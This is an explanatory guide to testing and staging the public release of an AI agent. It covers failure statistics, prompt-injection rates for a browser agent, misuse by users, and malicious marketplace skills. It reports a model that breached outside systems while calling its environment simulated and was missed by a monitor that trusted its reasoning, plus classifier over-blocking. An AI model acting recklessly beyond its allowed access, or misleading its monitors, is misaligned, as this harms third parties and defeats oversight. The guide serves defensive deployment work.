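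Few operators can run 6 million realistic tests, so most need to use ordinary code to rule out the worst failures, for example with a payment tool that only pays accounts the user has confirmed. They can then use the statistical tests for mistakes that users can recover from, such as a payment sent a day late.

### Why real failures cluster

The 3/n rule assumes that the test tasks are independent of one another and resemble the tasks users will bring. Neither assumption is likely to be true at the public stage.

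Attackers choose their tasks and try again after a failure. VentureBeat reports that a single prompt injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the attempts had been independent, 20 would have given a 98% success rate, so some targets were evidently much harder to attack than others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. The operator therefore has to measure what a persistent attacker can do to this agent, because that can't be inferred from a one-attempt test or from another product's results.

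Failures may also be concentrated among unusual users. If the assistant fails on 3 in 1,000 tasks, each of 100,000 users might see a failure about every 17 days. Or it might fail on every task for 300 of them, perhaps because their suppliers write dates in an unfamiliar format, and never fail for anyone else. Both cases produce 6,000 failures a day. A test set built from five colleagues' bills could contain no bills like those of the 300 users.

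*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by a factor of 100 or more. The paper also tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, and complied at least once with 74% when it answered each 10,000 times. These models are weak by current standards, so the percentages don't carry over to newer ones. Operators need many different scenarios as well as repeated runs of each. Running 50 scenarios 20 times each may give little more information than 50 tests, which support a bound of only about 6%.

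An update can make everyone's assistant fail at the same time. If all 2 million tasks failed on one day after 332 days without a failure, the average would also be about 6,000 failures a day. Strictly, each update also resets the count of clean tests, because the earlier tests were of a different version. The operator can send an update to 1% of users first, even long after the assistant has opened to everyone.

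### Forecasting failures too rare to see in tests

Several research groups have looked for ways to estimate how often rare failures occur without running millions of tests. A prompt that looks safe in one test may still cause a failure once in thousands of tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that probability for each test prompt, then studies how the highest probability rises as the number of prompts grows. If the highest probability is written as 1 in 10^k, k tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

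Here is an example with invented numbers. The worst of 100 prompts causes a failure once in 10,000 tries (k = 4), and the worst of 1,000 prompts does so once in 1,000 tries (k = 3). Each tenfold increase in prompts therefore multiplies k by 3/4. For 10,000 prompts, the forecast is k = 2.25, or one failure in about 180 tries of the worst prompt. For 100,000 prompts, it is k ≈ 1.7, or one in about 50. A developer could forecast this risk even if no test had failed so far.

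Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten riskiest prompts in the test set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried for one such forecast, about a third of the estimates were too low, which is the more dangerous error. The method also assumes that the public's prompts resemble the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt, assumptions that also weaken the 3/n rule. Applying it to agents takes a lot of computation, because each try may be a whole task with many tool calls.

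To estimate how often a model gives rare harmful answers, Angell and colleagues alter a copy of the model to give them more often, then correct for the change. If the copy gives a certain answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a model provider can use it, but an operator who rents the model usually can't. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) avoids this requirement by using a second model to help generate the test prompts. Its experiments on 12 models cover only one kind of failure, extreme use of computing resources.

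*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a more direct approach. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an old model, removes the last answer from each, has the new model write another, and counts the bad answers. Using about 1.3 million conversations, the company predicted how often its models would show 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of about ten.

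Another advantage of replayed conversations is that models rarely classify them as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost all traditional tests.

Agents are harder to simulate because replaying a task could send a real email. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools, using a copy of the original files and records of earlier tool calls. A program could barely distinguish the results from real sessions. If the five colleagues agree, the invoice assistant's operator could do the same with their past bills and a simulated bank.

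However, the colleagues' bills won't represent the public's, and some failures are too rare for this method to predict. OpenAI puts the method's limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. If each task were one message, a failure at that rate would happen ten times a day among 100,000 users. Forecasts are therefore most useful for deciding whether to admit the next group, and are too weak to justify admitting everyone at once.

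### Keeping the tests contained

Testing an agent can itself cause harm if the agent reaches real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. According to the prompts, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the environment and left it connected to the internet.

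In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured continuing.

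These incidents were rare. In its first review, Anthropic found three among 141,006 test runs in which the model could have reached the internet, so a thousand runs would probably have shown none. They also clustered, since four of the seven runs behind the four incidents involved attacks on the same company.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four, but testers sometimes give a model internet access on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute did so with Mythos 5 in a separate test, and the model took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

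The invoice assistant's tests need similar care, because telling the assistant that the bank is fake doesn't protect anyone if someone has connected a real one. The operator should use dummy credentials and block outside connections at the network level, where the assistant can't change the settings. Before each round of tests, a separate program should try to reach an outside address and cancel the round if it connects.

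Alarms should also respond to what the agent does, regardless of the reasons it gives. When Anthropic tested one of its new monitors on the incidents, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

### How Anthropic opened its browser agent

Anthropic has published attack rates at several points in the rollout of Claude in Chrome, an agent that reads pages, clicks and fills in forms in the user's browser. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the pilot began with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. The agent asked for confirmation before purchases and other high-risk actions, and Anthropic blocked it from some categories of website, including financial services. The company wanted real users because its own tests couldn't reproduce the variety of sites people visit and requests they make.

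| Date | Who could use it | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 23.6% without the new defences, 11.2% with them |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | An automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment | 10.7% for Sonnet 4 with the old safeguards, 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with the new ones |
| August 2026 | All paid plans | Stronger attacks from professional testers | 16.7% for Opus 4.5 with the November safeguards, 0–0.3% for Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 with the latest ones |

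At the start of the pilot, Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such agents without complete protection was a good idea. The rate came from a mode that skipped routine confirmations and that Anthropic didn't recommend to users. In November, Anthropic wrote that even a 1% rate was a "meaningful risk". It later reported on a support page that the rate for Opus 4.8 was below 0.08% in internal tests.

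Claude in Chrome became generally available in late August 2026, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026). By then, no attack in the original test succeeded against the newest models, even without extra safeguards, so Anthropic replaced that test with one that used stronger attacks. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* gives the results. With the best safeguards of November 2025, Opus 4.5 had let through 1.4% of attacks at the time, but it let through 16.7% in the new test. Without those safeguards it let through 17.6%, so the safeguards stopped almost none of the new attacks. Some test settings had also changed, but the stronger attacks are most likely the main reason for the increase.

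An attack rate therefore measures a defence only against the attacks that testers knew about. The 0–0.3% rate from August 2026 is a large improvement, achieved on a harder test, but it could rise again when attackers find new methods. The tests also don't cover every route of attack. In May 2026, Shrivastava reported in *Claude's Chrome extension vulnerable to exploitation despite a fix* that researchers had found a flaw in the extension itself that could let other browser extensions misuse Claude.

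Anthropic was careful to start small, publish bad results and improve its defences each time before it widened access. But its condition for wider access was imprecise, since it only aimed to get the rates "much closer to zero". With the general release, it also let the agent stop asking the user to approve actions that a safety classifier rates as safe. Widening the audience and the agent's freedom at the same time makes it harder to tell which change caused a new problem.

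The figures come from Anthropic's own tests, so they don't measure how often attackers reached real users. For the pilot, Anthropic also sought trusted testers without sensitive set-ups and blocked financial sites, which excluded the kind of work the invoice assistant does. An operator therefore can't use the pilot as evidence that an agent with a bank account is ready for the public.

### Does staging help if the tests are already good?

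A reasonable argument against staged release is that it adds little. Most new models are only slightly more capable than the ones before, so there is no sudden large change for a staged release to ease. If a company tests a model thoroughly, leaves a margin for error, makes it hard to manipulate and watches for misuse, a slow rollout should reveal no problems that these measures would miss. It also delays the benefits for everyone still waiting.

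The main reply is that companies seldom do all of this well. Anthropic, which has one of the more extensive testing programmes, acknowledges that its audits before release did not predict behaviour as serious as that in the four incidents. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests covered security, performance, privacy or similar requirements. They add that developers have no accepted standard for when an agent has been tested enough.

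The argument about small jumps is also weaker for agents than for models, because going from five colleagues to thousands of strangers is a large jump even if the software stays the same.

A staged release is best at catching faults that appear quickly in ordinary use, such as a misread currency. It protects less against attackers, who may ignore a service with 100 users until it has 100,000 bank accounts to steal from. A trial without incidents is therefore weak evidence of security, so the operator should pay people to attack the assistant during the trial and keep monitoring individual accounts for misuse after the trial ends.

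### What developers disclose about their agents

Outsiders often can't check how well a developer has tested an agent. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, collected public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each one, such as test results, known incidents and protection against harmful actions. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries.

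The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and 23 agents had no information about outside testing. Only four had a safety report about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A report on the underlying model is a poor substitute, because many of an agent's risks come from its tools, memory and permissions. The developers of nine agents published capability scores, often without any safety results.

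Information about stopping the agents was better but incomplete. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others could act autonomously but had no documented stop option. On some business platforms, customers could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the agent from use.

Missing documents don't prove that a developer ran no tests. Staufer and colleagues used only public information and developers' corrections, and just four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. The index is a year old, and some of these companies may have published more since. But a firm deciding whether to connect its bank account can't rely on tests it has never seen. It can ask the operator which version they tested, how many different scenarios they used, and how long the last practice halt took.

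## Preventing misuse by the agent's own users

On a laptop or a shared server, most controls protect the user from the agent's mistakes. At the public stage, the user may be a fraudster, and the same controls protect them too. A fraudster can approve a harmful action when prompted, and a separate container keeps their files private, as it does for any other user.

Suppose the developer of the invoice assistant adds a function that writes invoices and emails them to users' customers. It saves a plumber an evening a week, but a fraudster can use it to bill thousands of firms for goods they never ordered. Authentication and authorisation don't prevent this, because the fraudster is a genuine account holder using their own mailbox.

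### Whom users can harm

The right response depends on who gets hurt.

- Third parties: a user sends false invoices, steals passwords or runs a romance scam. The victims usually have no account with the operator, so they need a way to report harm without one.
- The service and its other customers: a user resells access, pays with a stolen card or tries to extract other people's data. The operator can often see this in its own records.
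- The users themselves: a shop owner stops checking the assistant's payments, or follows its tax advice without asking an accountant. Suspending the account would only make things worse. Spending limits help more, as do regular checks against the bank statement.

### What recent threat reports describe

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles were Claude personas. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, who had to pay to keep chatting. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and the model almost always stayed in character. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with Apple,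 Google and the other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

In another case, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. Members of the same group also carried out further attacks for about three weeks through a victim's account, using a stolen API key, which lets a program use a model at the owner's expense.

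Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's sources as detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware and similar tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

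Google gets some of its evidence of misuse from victims. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attack that Google's security company, Mandiant, investigated. The attacker broke into an organisation's cloud servers and used a programming chatbot with written instructions to steal thousands of other organisations' credentials in under six hours. Google also found an exposed server that held more than 23,800 stolen secrets and a folder named after OpenClaw, which suggests the attackers were running that agent. A Chinese espionage group was using Google's own model, Gemini, to build an attack tool, and Google disabled the group's access.

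In September, Google said it had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets. Its next report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026), describes a program that found and exploited weaknesses without a human in the loop and links that program to activity against French websites, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*.

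The misuse cases OpenAI has reported recently mostly involve people using ChatGPT as an assistant. In October it banned accounts behind two influence operations, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The Russian one ran a fake think tank in Latin America, and OpenAI found references to it in internal reports the operators had written with ChatGPT. The Iranian one placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen media outlets under invented bylines. OpenAI didn't say how many accounts were involved. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an earlier case that was closer to an agent, in which a fake dating agency combined manual prompts with an automated chatbot to target young men in Indonesia.

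The reports are good evidence of how users get around controls, but they can't show how often misuse happens, because companies pick these cases for being unusual and can't report misuse they never noticed.

### Usage rules and identity checks

Usage rules prohibit actions such as sending an invoice for goods nobody ordered. They stop honest people who didn't know where the limit was, and give the operator a clear basis for closing an account. Rules are easiest to enforce when the operator doesn't have to guess the user's intent. Anthropic found researchers working on toxins that could have led to either medicines or weapons. It banned them for evading its regional restrictions, which is far easier to establish than what the toxins were for. But rules can't stop users who lie, and vague rules can deter honest users whose work merely looks suspicious.

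Identity checks stop people from signing up under invented names and make it harder for them to return after a ban. But one account can hide many people. Anthropic traced a grant application for research on the smallpox family of viruses to a reseller's account. The reseller had more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Attackers can also use stolen cards and keys to pass as someone else.

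The checks can cause problems for honest users. The operator may have to store passport scans, which are valuable to thieves. Some people have no suitable documents, and others, such as dissidents, have good reasons to stay anonymous. An operator can reduce these problems by asking for more proof only when a user wants the agent to do more. The invoice assistant's operator could require just an email address to read bills, but a company registration number and a bank account in the same name to send invoices.

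### Limits on rate and spending

A daily cap on an agent's actions or spending limits the damage one account can do. It also helps honest users whose login has been stolen or who have stopped checking what the agent does. But attackers can stay below any cap by using more accounts.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from its models, which can help a competitor copy a model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests with the same extraction pattern during two days in July 2026. Users averaged fewer than four requests each, so no reasonable limit per account would have stopped them. OpenAI blocked a method of recovering hidden reasoning from other users' encrypted data and added checks on its models' output.

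Limits should therefore also apply to things that several accounts may share, such as a bank account or payment card. This requires storing identifiers that link users, and it can penalise people who share them innocently, such as two firms with the same accountant. Limits can also block busy customers, such as a wholesaler that sends 400 genuine invoices on the last day of the month.

### Refusals

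A model can refuse a harmful request, or a classifier (a separate program that sorts requests by risk) can block it first. Both work best when the harm is visible in the request itself. Anthropic describes an Iranian user who developed malware and phishing pages across 16 organisations' free accounts. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but refused less consistently when the user split the work into small tasks across later sessions.

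A refusal can also lead the user to try another provider's model, leaving that provider to deal with the attempt. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills because of its safeguards. They switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

Honest users also run into refusals. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* acknowledges that the model's first safeguards, which triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes caught harmless requests. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had cut biology-related blocks by about 85%, mostly benefiting people with everyday questions about things like lab results. The size of the cut suggests that many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. TecnoAndroid's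 *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* describes a cybersecurity example in which Fable 5.1's safeguards treated a request to log in to a cloud server as high-risk, even though Fable had set up the cloud account itself.

### Restricted tools for new accounts

An operator can withhold the riskiest tools from new accounts. The invoice assistant might let a new user draft invoices immediately but send them only to customers who already appear in the user's mailbox. The operator enforces this limit in ordinary code, and it stops people who plan to sign up, send a thousand invoices and disappear.

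Restricting new accounts is less effective against patient attackers, who can prepare accounts in advance. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. An account's age is therefore a poor reason to trust it. The operator should lift restrictions after other people have confirmed good outcomes, such as when customers accept a firm's invoices. A newly founded firm, which has no past customers, will still find the service less useful in its first weeks.

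### Monitoring across sessions

Some misuse is visible only across many sessions or accounts. No single chat on the dating apps revealed the business behind it, but thousands of personas followed the same script. To find such patterns, the operator has to keep records for longer than one conversation.

Anthropic keeps data from its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days by default. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the stated reasons are to catch new attacks and abuse spread over several requests, and to reduce wrongful blocks. It also warns customers that a US government framework for sharing models before release uses a 30-day window too, which brings safety monitoring and possible government access closer together. But attackers like services that keep no data. One platform for virus researchers sent its requests through a service with zero data retention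 to hide their contents.

An operator can monitor for misuse while storing less of its users' data. Anthropic plans to let some customers keep the data on their own infrastructure and to run its automated monitoring there. The operator of the invoice assistant can look for fraud using recipients, amounts, bank account numbers and complaints, without keeping the text of users' mail.

A company's monitoring still covers only its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in their work. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, a second model to suggest replies to its human workers, and a third to edit pictures.

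Even an accurate monitor will flag many honest users if fraud is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 users are fraudsters, and the monitor flags 90% of fraudsters and 1% of honest users. It will flag 90 fraudsters and 999 honest users, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts will belong to fraudsters. Running a second, independent check with the same error rates on those accounts would leave 81 fraudsters and about 10 honest users flagged. A flag from one monitor is therefore enough reason to delay an invoice and have someone look at it, but not to close an account.

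### Suspension and appeal

Suspending a user stops the current harm, but determined users often return. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform for virus researchers and worked with partners to shut down the networks it used. The platform regained access within days, and within weeks its developer was working from accounts under new identities. The operator should try to find every linked account before suspending any of them, and block whatever the user would need to start again. After OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Cambodia, it blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

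If the operator wrongly locks an honest firm out of the invoice assistant on the day wages are due, the firm's staff may go unpaid. The operator can usually limit the harm from a wrongful suspension by blocking only the suspicious function and letting the user read and export their records. It should tell the user which rule the account appears to have broken, but it can leave out details that would help a fraudster avoid detection next time. Someone who didn't make the original decision should hear the appeal, within a day or two if the firm can't operate without the service.

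### One model with two levels of access

A model that can find security flaws is useful to both defenders and attackers, and their requests may look identical. Anthropic's solution, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), is to release one underlying model in two forms. Fable is open to the public and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

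Fable's classifiers block tasks such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and most biology research. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a less capable model usually answers these requests instead. For security work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access to Mythos and other recent models.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
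|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests and developing attack code | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

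Individuals have to show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and confirm that they have certain security controls. Applicants for Red Team Access also need background checks and evidence of their work, such as professional certificates or public research. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data at every level, and can withdraw access at any time.

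The security controls matter because a verified account is a better target for thieves. Anthropic requires applicants to replace API keys at least every seven days. Under that rule, the stolen key that attackers used for three weeks would have stopped working within a week. Anthropic will also soon stop accepting long-lived keys at any level.

The two-level scheme seems to be getting less disruptive. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. The figure doesn't show how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models acknowledges that the company blocks some harmless work to widen its safety margin.

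It is harder to tell whether the scheme prevents attacks. The only misuse of Fable or Mythos in Anthropic's September threat report is one attempt to copy a model's abilities. But the period the report covers ended less than three months after Fable became available, and attackers may have found older models easier to use.

OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders on April 30, 2026. The newsletter's author applied to Anthropic's programme after Claude blocked them one morning, and was approved that afternoon. The forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* describes a user who failed OpenAI's verification even though the outside identity check had apparently succeeded. Support replied that it couldn't explain or override the result, and that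 the programme allowed no retries or appeals. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which is a much better policy because honest people will sometimes fail an automated check.

The operator of a public agent can't automatically pass special access on to its users. Anthropic requires separate approval for serving customers and doesn't yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model directly. But operators can apply the same principle themselves by keeping one version of their software and giving verified users more tools.

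### Hosted and downloadable agents

All these measures depend on somebody running the service. If the invoice assistant's developer publishes it as open-source software, a fraudster can download it, delete the limits and run it on a rented server. The developer won't know about it and can't stop it. Safe default settings still protect honest users, but a fraudster can change them in minutes.

If the agent uses a hosted model, the model provider may be able to cancel the fraudster's key, unless the key is stolen or the fraudster has another. The provider can't do this when the agent uses a model on the user's own machines. Anthropic banned a subscriber who had used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's intelligence service. The ban ended Claude's help with the design, but the platform runs on local models and continued to work. ITPro's *We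 can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a Chinese group attacking US medical facilities that ran its local model on cloud servers it had broken into.

There are good reasons to publish agents anyway. Anyone can check what the code does with their mail, and users don't have to give their data to a host or depend on a company's or a government's decisions. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and a US export control directive followed three days later, after researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes about two weeks of work with the government and other partners to review the problem. Customers lost access in the meantime, regardless of what they had been using the models for. The ability to withdraw a dangerous model is a benefit of hosting, but it is also a risk for a hospital that relies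 on an agent. A local agent also gives an alternative to security researchers whom a classifier has wrongly blocked, and to people whose government wants to monitor what they ask.

The harm that openness adds depends on what the software lets attackers do that they couldn't do before. Fraudsters can already send false invoices with an ordinary email program, so publishing the invoice assistant gives them little. The case for publishing is weaker for tools made for attacks. Anthropic found that freely available frameworks such as PentAGI now reproduce much of the software that a suspected state-sponsored group used in 2025. A developer can also publish the assistant's code but host the service that sends invoices from a trusted address. Fraudsters could still copy the program, but they wouldn't get the trust that recipients place in that address.

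### A user who sends fraudulent invoices

Suppose a fraudster signs up for the hosted assistant, planning to bill 5,000 firms for office supplies they never ordered. The fraudster accepts the rule against false invoices without reading it, and passes the identity check because they control a real company with a bank account in its name.

The model doesn't refuse, because "write an invoice for printer paper" is a normal request and nothing in it shows that the paper doesn't exist. The limits on new accounts are the first obstacle. If the operator lets each new account invoice only five new recipients a day, reaching 5,000 firms from one account takes 1,000 days. The fraudster could do it in ten days with 100 accounts, but would need 100 companies and 100 bank accounts to pass the identity check, so the limit and the check are much stronger together than either is alone.

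The most useful information comes from the recipients, whom the fraudster doesn't control. Every invoice to a new recipient can include a link to report that the recipient didn't order anything. Suppose 5% of recipients use it, independently of one another, and the operator holds all of an account's outgoing invoices after two reports. The operator then has a 72% chance of stopping the fraudster within the first 50 invoices and 96% within the first 100. Up to 100 firms may have received a false bill by then, so the operator should write to all of them and alert the bank that holds the fraudster's account. It should also search for other accounts with the same payment details or nearly identical invoices.

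An honest firm could also receive two reports, for example if a customer's new bookkeeper doesn't recognise an order. While the operator investigates, the firm should still be able to pay its own bills and read its records. It can appeal by sending an order confirmation or a delivery note, which the operator can check by phoning the customer on a number it found independently.

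## Listing the agent in a marketplace and vetting what others publish

At the marketplace stage, other firms install their own copies of the invoice assistant and extend them with skills from authors the developer doesn't know. The developer can't see most of these copies or change their settings. Each buyer has to decide whether to let a stranger's software read the firm's mail and pay its bills.

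### Publisher, marketplace operator and installer

The publisher uploads an agent, a skill or an MCP server. The marketplace operator decides who may publish and can remove a listing. The installer adds the software to their own system and decides what it can access. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) similarly divides the MCP ecosystem into servers, registries, and the host applications that connect to them.

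Each party knows something the others don't. The publisher knows what the software is for. The marketplace operator can see every version and notice when several accounts upload nearly the same file. The installer knows what the agent can reach. A skill that reads every file it finds is much riskier on a machine with access to the firm's bank login than on an empty test machine, so no marketplace can certify a skill as safe for everyone.

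*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, a report by the security company Snyk (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), recommends that publishers put everything a skill needs into the package and deliver updates through the store. Marketplace operators should hold any skill with a critical finding until a person has checked it. Installers should read a skill before using it and not rely on its download count, which publishers can inflate.

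The invoice assistant's developer may have two of these roles, because they publish the assistant and may also build it with other people's skills. If one of those skills is malicious, the developer passes it on to every buyer.

### Why a skill is harder to vet than an app

The installer copies a skill's folder to the place where the agent looks for skills. The agent can then follow the skill's instructions using whatever files, accounts and credentials it already has. A skill has no barrier of its own like the one on a phone, where the operating system blocks an app from using the camera or contacts without permission.

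In *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), Pandey, Singh and colleagues examined 6,309 skill listings from ClawHub and another store, skillsmp. Half contained evidence that the skill could run commands. About a third could read files, slightly fewer could change files or send data over the internet, and 13% could reach credentials. An AI model inferred these abilities from the skills' contents, so the figures don't measure how often the skills used them.

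The instructions are also hard to judge. Suppose a VAT skill for the invoice assistant contains the sentence "If a total looks wrong, send the invoice to our checking service." This is a useful feature for one firm but breaches another's contract with a supplier. The sentence isn't malware, and its effect depends on which invoices the agent reads and how the model interprets "looks wrong".

Harm is also difficult to trace back to a skill. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) reports on research by Noma Security that contrasts skills with MCP servers. An operator can log the request and response when an agent calls an MCP tool, but when the agent loads a skill, the log can show that the skill was present, not which sentence in it led the agent to, for example, send an email.

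Finally, a skill can change after the store has approved it. The publisher may release an update, or the skill may fetch new instructions from a website every time it runs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a skill for Moltbook, a social network for agents, that regularly re-downloaded its own instructions. Moltbook's operator could have used it to send new instructions to the agents of 1.5 million users without any store seeing the change.

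Skills without such downloads are more stable than many MCP servers. An installed skill usually stays the same until someone updates it by hand, according to Noma, whereas an MCP server set to the "latest" version can load new code every time the agent starts.

### What happened on ClawHub

In early February 2026 the security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public store, and found 341 malicious ones. According to Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting*, 335 of them seemed to come from a single campaign. They posed as cryptocurrency tools, video summarisers and updaters, and some were named with misspellings of "ClawHub".

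The skills' documentation looked professional, but the program it listed for users to install first was malware. On Macs, it stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. By February 16, Koi had found 824 malicious skills in the store, which had grown to more than 10,700 skills. Some of the new malicious skills were disguised as security scanners.

*MalSkillBench* (2026) reports that two accounts published 569 of the 703 malicious ClawHub skills it analysed. About 86% used a fake prerequisite like those Koi found.

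OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, check every skill. VirusTotal compared each package with known malware and had a language model summarise what unfamiliar packages did. ClawHub automatically approved skills rated benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned every active skill daily. The developers called the scan "not a silver bullet", because a harmful instruction in ordinary language doesn't match any virus signature.

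Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May and found five malicious skills that users could still download. It reports that some had passed the store's scanners. Three carried malware that steals data from Macs, and another company had publicly reported one of these in March, about two months earlier.

The other two used the agent to make money for their publishers. The first offered supposedly neutral advice on banks and brokers, but sent users to links that earned its publisher a commission. It fetched the links from the publisher's website, so the publisher could change the recommendations after installation. The second had agents pool cryptocurrency in a scheme to profit at later buyers' expense. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

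In June, ClawHub began checking skills before publication, according to OpenClaw's announcement. An AI reviewer called ClawScan now weighs the results of several scanners and gives each skill a verdict. One of the scanners, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, looks for risks in a skill's instructions as well as its code. Each skill also gets a "Skill Card" that lists its publisher, its abilities and what ClawScan found.

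### Vulnerable, suspicious and malicious

A malicious skill is one whose author meant to cause harm. A vulnerable skill has an honest author, but attackers could exploit it, for example because it prints a password in the chat or reads web pages that could contain a prompt injection. A skill is suspicious when a reviewer has found something in it that still needs an explanation, which may be innocent.

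A payment skill for the invoice assistant is malicious if it secretly replaces suppliers' account numbers, vulnerable if it takes account numbers from any email without confirming them, and suspicious if it requests access to the bank and the reviewer doesn't yet know why.

OpenClaw's *Security Audits* separates a skill's risk level, which describes how much the skill could do when used as intended, from its audit status, which indicates how users should respond. A well-made payment skill can therefore have a high risk level even if nobody suspects its author.

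### Why the estimates differ so much

Published estimates of the share of skills that are unsafe range from under 1% to almost half, but researchers counted different things. In *Malicious Or Not*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills from three stores and the code-hosting site GitHub, and found that scanners had flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23.0% on Skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory.

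| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Koi | Malicious skills on ClawHub, early February 2026 | 341 of 2,857 (11.9%) |
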